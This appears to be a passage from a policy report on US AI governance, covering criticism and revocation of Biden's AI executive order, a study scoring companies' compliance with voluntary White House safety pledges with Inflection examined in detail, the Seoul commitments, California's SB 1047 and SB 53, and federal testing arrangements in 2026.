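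Hoffman also applied a different standard to competition than to safety. He wanted the government to monitor the largest AI systems before they caused a disaster, but he opposed monitoring for anti-competitive conduct because he had seen no harm so far. A regulator would find out whether he was right by monitoring. Startups that want funding or computing power from a large company have good reason not to complain about that company in public.

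Hoffman was a Microsoft director dismissing scrutiny from which Microsoft had a lot to lose, so his assurance about the FTC should count for less than his views on red-teaming. There is still a reasonable case for keeping the FTC out, because an investigation can discourage partnerships that young companies need, and Hoffman knew that market well.

### The free-market objection

Hoffman's complaint about the FTC was a small part of a broader case against the order. Adam Thierer, an analyst at a free-market think tank, warned that the administration was ready to turn voluntary guidelines into a "back-door regulatory regime for AI", according to the R Street Institute's *Biden touts safety in AI order that gives feds more control*. He and Chilson expanded on this criticism before a House subcommittee on 21 March 2024.

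Critics of the order first argued that Biden lacked the authority. Thierer (2024) said the order restricted innovation with a law meant to encourage production. Chilson, who works for a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, gave three reasons why the Defense Production Act could not support the reporting duty. The act lets a president spur defense production but not supervise an industry indefinitely. The Constitution leaves lawmaking to Congress, which was considering dozens of AI bills at the time. And the act is for emergencies, but the United States already led the world in AI and had no shortage of it.

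The government's answer became clearer that September, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a lasting version of the duty in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). As Chilson had guessed, the bureau relied on its power to survey the industrial base, placing the rule within its existing regulations on such surveys. That power is a plausible basis for asking companies questions, which is most of what section 4.2 did. It is a weaker basis for asking the same questions forever, and the government usually conducts these surveys to decide where to expand production. Trump revoked the order before any court had settled the matter.

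The other objection was that voluntary rules harden. Chilson explained how this could happen without a vote in Congress:

1. A company that claims to follow a standard and does not do so may face an FTC case for deception.
2. The FTC may use published best practices to decide whether a company has acted unfairly, even if the company never adopted them.
3. A court may treat NIST's testing standards as the level of care that a company owes to people it could harm.

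This worry had some basis. In July 2023 Biden's chief of staff, Jeff Zients, promised to use "every lever that we have in the federal government" to enforce the commitments, according to KSL's *Top AI developers commit to security testing, clear labeling of AI-generated content*.

The deception route does not seem objectionable. If a company wins customers by promising to test its models and then does not test them, existing law should apply to it as to any other seller. Chilson has a better point about unfairness and the standard of care, because those could bind companies that never promised anything.

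Hoffman says officials first asked the companies what they could do, which partly answers this criticism. On this view, the companies knew what the government wanted, and the duties reflected practices they had already called feasible, so the government did not impose them covertly.

That is a good answer to the charge that the order was impractical or burdensome, but it does not answer the charge that Biden lacked authority, because seven companies cannot consent on behalf of Congress or of a developer that took no part in the talks. A statute would answer that charge, and both critics thought Congress should make these decisions. However, Thierer wanted a much lighter law than most AI safety advocates do, and he wanted it to override state rules.

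### Revocation

Thierer also warned that a different president could change the order "with the stroke of a pen". Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda and gave no reason specific to AI. Three days later, in the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever hindered American dominance in AI.

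The law firm A&O Shearman concluded in *President Trump rescinds Biden's AI executive order and announces AI investment* that the revocation immediately ended work on the main safety and transparency requirements for developers. The Commerce Department's reporting rule was still a proposal.

In October 2023, before the order was issued, an interviewer raised this problem by asking Hoffman whether he would still support AI regulation if an administration he opposed were enforcing it. "I am always worried about things that resemble orange fungus," he replied, according to Axios. He was presumably joking about Trump, and he left a serious question unanswered. A president can abandon an executive order without Congress but needs Congress to repeal a statute.

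At the Council on Foreign Relations, Hoffman did not seem alarmed by the loss. He predicted that "the vast majority" of the companies would continue the practices anyway because they were good things to do. Three days earlier, the Associated Press had published an interview with him, *Reid Hoffman says AI could ultimately benefit the human experience*. Liedtke (2025) asked whether he agreed with Trump's Silicon Valley supporters that it was time to ease the Biden-era "rigorous regulation of tech." "I do," Hoffman said, and he hoped for "much more enablement of technology innovation."

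These statements do not contradict each other, because Hoffman could want less antitrust enforcement and still want reports on the largest AI models. Liedtke had asked about technology in general, and Hoffman's complaints about Biden in that interview concerned cryptocurrency and officials who disliked large technology companies. Hoffman also said that an existential risk would justify more protective effort than an everyday one. He referred to the "incoming administration", so he may have given the interview before Trump revoked the order.

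Still, Hoffman agreed that regulation should ease without making an exception for the AI order, and when he praised the order three days later, he did not call for a replacement. His prediction also leaves out the order's compulsory part. Companies may well keep testing their models because testing is useful to them, but they have much less reason to send the government results that make them look bad. And if the vast majority behave well without a mandate, the mandate's main purpose is to reach the companies that don't.

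## Whether the pledges were kept, and the case for a statute

The White House set up no system for tracking whether companies kept their voluntary commitments. Wang and colleagues checked the companies' own publications against 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the pledges. They estimate that by the end of 2024, the sixteen companies could show that they had carried out about half of what they promised.

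### What the companies could show

The researchers gathered public information up to 31 December 2024. Two of them separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, giving a point only where a company had published enough to show it had met the indicator. They agreed on 363, about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. The researchers attributed much of the disagreement to the wording of the pledges. If two people with a detailed rubric disagree about a quarter of the time, a company can hardly be sure whether it has complied.

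The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30, or 83.3%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cutoff, came last with 13.3%.

Companies scored well on pledges that required little of them. All sixteen published their models' capabilities, which also advertises the models. The average for watermarking was 92%, but half the companies got their points by default because they made no audio or images with AI. The lowest average, 17%, was for protecting model weights, with eleven companies at zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but that figure counts Palantir at 100%, while the text lists Palantir among the eleven at zero.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

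### Inflection's 11 points

Inflection scored 11 out of 30, or 36.7%. The other six companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 74.4%.

| Pledge | Inflection's points | Inflection's score | Average of all 16 companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 0 of 3 | 0% | 35% |
| Sharing information about risks | 1 of 4 | 25% | 53% |
| Guarding model weights | 0 of 3 | 0% | 17% |
| Rewarding outsiders who find flaws | 1 of 2 | 50% | 34% |
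| Marking AI-generated sound and images | 4 of 4 | 100% | 92% |
| Public reports on new models | 3 of 7 | 43% | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 2 of 4 | 50% | 55% |
| Work on society's great challenges | 0 of 3 | 0% | 35% |

The four points for marking sound and images came by default. Without them, Inflection had 7 points out of 26, or 27%.

Inflection earned some of its other points for real work. Only Inflection and Google got credit for empowering their trust and safety teams. Inflection got it because its team could block malicious users and put safeguards in place. The company also earned points for running a pilot bug bounty, publishing a list of Pi's limitations, and working with Thorn, an organization that fights child sexual abuse.

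The zero for red-teaming is more awkward because Inflection had said in July 2023 that it was already keeping that pledge. Wang and colleagues found no evidence that its internal tests covered misuse, societal risks and national security, and no details of its external tests. They found that Inflection restricted access to its data and code but had not mentioned its model weights. They also found no published safety evaluations or results from adversarial tests.

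The study measures disclosure, so none of this proves that Inflection skipped the tests or left its weights unguarded. Only the pledge on public reports was a promise to publish anything, and a company with excellent security may have good reasons to keep quiet about it. That excuse is weaker for bounties, which are of little use if researchers don't know about them, yet the average there was only 34%. Inflection also had a technical defense for its missing reports in the frontier clause.

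### What the scores leave out

A high score can also overstate how well a company kept its pledges. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, written a year after the pledges, cited a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed through its internal tests of GPT-4o in a week. According to a whistleblower, the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. Wang and colleagues excluded press reports and leaks, so a report like this could not affect the score of OpenAI, which they ranked highest.

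Transformer also quoted Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks AI laboratories' safety work. He thought most companies technically met most of the commitments, but often weakly. For example, the bounty programs at Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety limits. He also said that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, a capability the pledges specifically mention. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking, a possible precursor to self-copying.

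The two assessments conflict on OpenAI's bounties. Stein-Perlman said in 2024 that the program excluded problems with the company's models, while Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks. The program may have changed in the months between the assessments, or the assessors may have read a vague pledge differently.

The pledges' effect is even harder to determine, because a company gets the same credit for testing its models whether it started because of the pledge or would have done so anyway. The July signatories averaged 69% and the September group 44.6%, although both had more than fifteen months to act. Wang and colleagues suspected that the first group's existing business practices fitted the commitments better. That seems likely, since the White House had started with the frontier companies, which had the largest safety teams and the most to lose from a scandal.

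In 2024, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review had more directly asked the seven original signatories what they had done. All except Inflection answered. According to Wang and colleagues, she found more progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research than on sharing information, letting outsiders report flaws and publishing reports.

### When a signatory's staff leave

By then Suleyman, Simonyan and most of Inflection's 70 employees had left for Microsoft. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced on 19 March 2024 in *Mustafa Suleyman, DeepMind and Inflection Co-founder, joins Microsoft to lead Copilot* (2024) that Suleyman and Simonyan would form a new AI organization there. Suleyman told Bloomberg (2024) that Inflection had not found an effective business model.

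The remaining company turned to business customers. Inflection AI's *The new Inflection* (2024) offered its technology to developers and other companies. In August 2024 the company began to limit free use of Pi, according to Axios' *Inflection caps its Pi chatbot amid enterprise pivot* (2024). Tech Brew's *Inflection's CEO on how the startup has pivoted in the past year* (2025) described the new chief executive, Sean White, as less interested in pursuing superintelligence than in practical uses. Renascence's *Inflection AI relaunches with Pi Journeys after Microsoft exit* (2026) reported that Inflection returned to consumers in August 2026 with a companion product, Pi Journeys.

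Microsoft said it had hired people and had not bought a company. It also reportedly paid Inflection $650 million, and the Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation, according to Fung's *As AI booms, Microsoft's deal with a startup comes under federal investigation*. The commission wanted to know whether the companies had arranged the deal to avoid antitrust review. Such a review can follow any acquisition worth $119 million or more, according to Engadget's *FTC launches an antitrust probe into Microsoft's deal with Inflection AI*. Hoffman had opposed the commission's scrutiny of AI companies.

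Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened its own inquiry in July 2024 and cleared the deal on 4 September (*Microsoft / Inflection inquiry*, 2024). The CMA explained its reasons in a summary, *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection*. It treated the deal as a merger because Microsoft had hired almost all of the team and licensed the technology, but cleared it because Pi had a very small share of the market and put little pressure on its rivals.

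The CMA reasoned that AI technology quickly goes out of date, so the core of a company that develops models is the team that knows how to build them. By that reasoning, a company that loses its team will struggle to keep its pledges. Inflection, which signed in July 2023, still existed, but most of the people who could test its models and guard its weights now worked elsewhere.

The damage was limited here because Microsoft had signed the same pledges and scored 73.3%. But Microsoft had no duty to adopt Inflection's stricter policy of not launching models that failed its internal evaluations. Some of Inflection's points at the end of 2024, including those for its safety team and its bounty, came from documents it had published in 2023, and those documents probably describe a team that had mostly left.

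A statute would handle such a deal better because it can place duties on whoever trains or releases a model. Those duties would apply to Microsoft's new models and to whatever Inflection still offered, regardless of which commitments each company had signed.

### The Seoul commitments

Two months after the exodus, Inflection made more promises. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists it among sixteen companies that agreed to publish a safety framework for severe risks before a summit in France in early 2025. According to the law firm Freshfields, each framework had to set out which risks the company would consider intolerable. The companies also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

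Inflection appears to have missed the deadline. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated list by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, includes it among eight companies that had agreed to the commitments but had not yet published a framework, though IBM and Samsung had published related documents. Twelve other companies had published frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies (December 2025 Update)* (2025) still counted twelve companies with frameworks, out of the twenty that had signed by then.

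This is a clearer failure than any in Inflection's score for the White House pledges, because the company had promised to publish a document by a set date. Inflection was already changing course when it signed, though the fact that it was no longer trying to build frontier models may help explain why it didn't publish.

Wang and colleagues recommended making voluntary commitments more precise, suiting them to each kind of company, and adding some means of public verification, such as a report after six months. They did not conclude that governments should replace the commitments with law. But the Seoul promise to publish a framework had a deadline and was easy to verify, and eight of twenty companies had not met it. Better drafting makes a broken promise easier to spot, but it doesn't give anyone a way to enforce it.

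### The case for a statute

The usual argument for a statute is that the pledges carry no penalties, nobody monitors them and each company sets its own tests. Existing law on deception helps little, because a regulator would have trouble proving that a company broke a promise that doesn't specify what counts as keeping it.

Competition makes the problem worse. In written testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Harris (2024) recalled that Facebook's owner cut back on viral videos in 2018 to improve the time people spent on its platforms. TikTok took advantage, and Facebook later brought the same kind of video back. Harris called the White House commitments positive steps but "not enough." The Facebook example explains why even a well-meaning company might want the law to bind its rivals, though one social media company's choice doesn't show that AI developers would behave the same way.

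The first serious attempt at such a law was SB 1047, a California bill by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to test them for the ability to cause critical harm, such as attacks on infrastructure or help with biological weapons, and to take steps to reduce the risks they found. It would also have protected employees who reported problems.

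Brice (2024) reported in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* that Wiener argued the bill was a "light-touch" measure in line with safety commitments companies had already made. On this view, the bill would mostly have turned existing promises into law, so companies that meant to keep them had little to fear from it.

That is a good argument about testing, which all the White House signatories had promised. It is less convincing about the rest of the bill, which would have required companies to act on the dangers they found, a new obligation even for those that had kept every pledge.

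The companies' positions on the bill did not match their records on the pledges. OpenAI, which later scored highest for compliance, urged Governor Newsom not to sign the bill, arguing that regulation should be federal to avoid a patchwork of state laws. Elon Musk supported it, although his company xAI had not joined the White House pledges. Anthropic won amendments and then declined to explicitly support or oppose the final version. OpenAI's objection to a patchwork is reasonable, but Brice noted that there was no comprehensive federal law to wait for.

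Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it applied strict standards even to basic functions if a large system performed them, and he asked a group of researchers to propose something better. In his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener called the laboratories' commitments admirable but said that voluntary promises "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public".

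### What pledges do better

Pledges are quicker to obtain than laws. The White House got its first signatures about two months after convening chief executives in May 2023, while California took until September 2025 to pass a law on frontier models. Pledges are also easy to revise, as the White House did for its second group of signatories. Several people told Transformer that pledges let policymakers see how possible rules might work in practice.

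Some of those prototypes became rules. Executive Order 14110 took up parts of three pledges, and California's SB 53 went further. It requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, which makes part of the Seoul promise compulsory. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model, much as the White House signatories had promised, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. The state can fine a company up to $1 million per violation.

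SB 53 is good evidence that voluntary commitments can prepare the way for a statute. By 2025 legislators could look at existing frameworks and require more companies to have one. The law also avoids SB 1047's main difficulty, because it mostly requires companies to disclose and follow their own plans and does not set how safe a model must be.

But SB 53 would not have covered Inflection, because it uses the same computing threshold as Biden's order, which Inflection-2 did not reach. A legislature that wants to exempt small companies has to set a threshold, and a pledge can apply to companies below it. Still, even supporters of the pledges usually expected law to follow. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed the Seoul commitments but said formal regulation would have to back them up, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

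### After January 2025

Hoffman predicted that the vast majority of companies would keep up their safety practices after Trump revoked the order. So far he looks right about testing but wrong about some of the harder promises.

Companies continued testing. In early 2026 the Commerce Department announced agreements with frontier laboratories to test models before release (Frazier and Rozenshtein, *AI Governance by Phone Call*, 2026). But that July a panel of seven reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if their systems became too dangerous. The panel called this "moving the goalposts" (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). It gave Anthropic the best grade, a C+.

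The institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and several of its reviewers share that concern, so the grades may be harsh. There is much less room for opinion about whether a company has deleted a promise from its own policy. The Seoul commitments came close to a promise to pause, but they let each company set its own danger level, so a company could raise that level as its models approached it. SB 53 would not prevent this, since it lets a company change its framework as long as it publishes the change and its reasons.

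The federal government, meanwhile, returned to voluntary measures. In May 2026 Trump was about to sign an order under which developers could give officials early access to their most capable models. The leaked draft expressly ruled out mandatory licensing, and Frazier and Rozenshtein described it as about as modest as such an order could be. But Trump called off the signing a few hours beforehand, after David Sacks warned him that voluntary review could become licensing.

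Trump issued a version of the order on 2 June that provided for access up to 30 days before release and again disclaimed any licensing requirement. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and OpenAI at first limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) called the result licensing in practice.

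Sacks was therefore partly right, although officials forced the withdrawal through export controls, not the voluntary framework. A company will think hard before declining a voluntary test if the government can pull its product by other means. Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned in May that, without settled rules, officials would get access through back channels, on terms that varied from case to case. They thought stability would have to come from Congress. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026).
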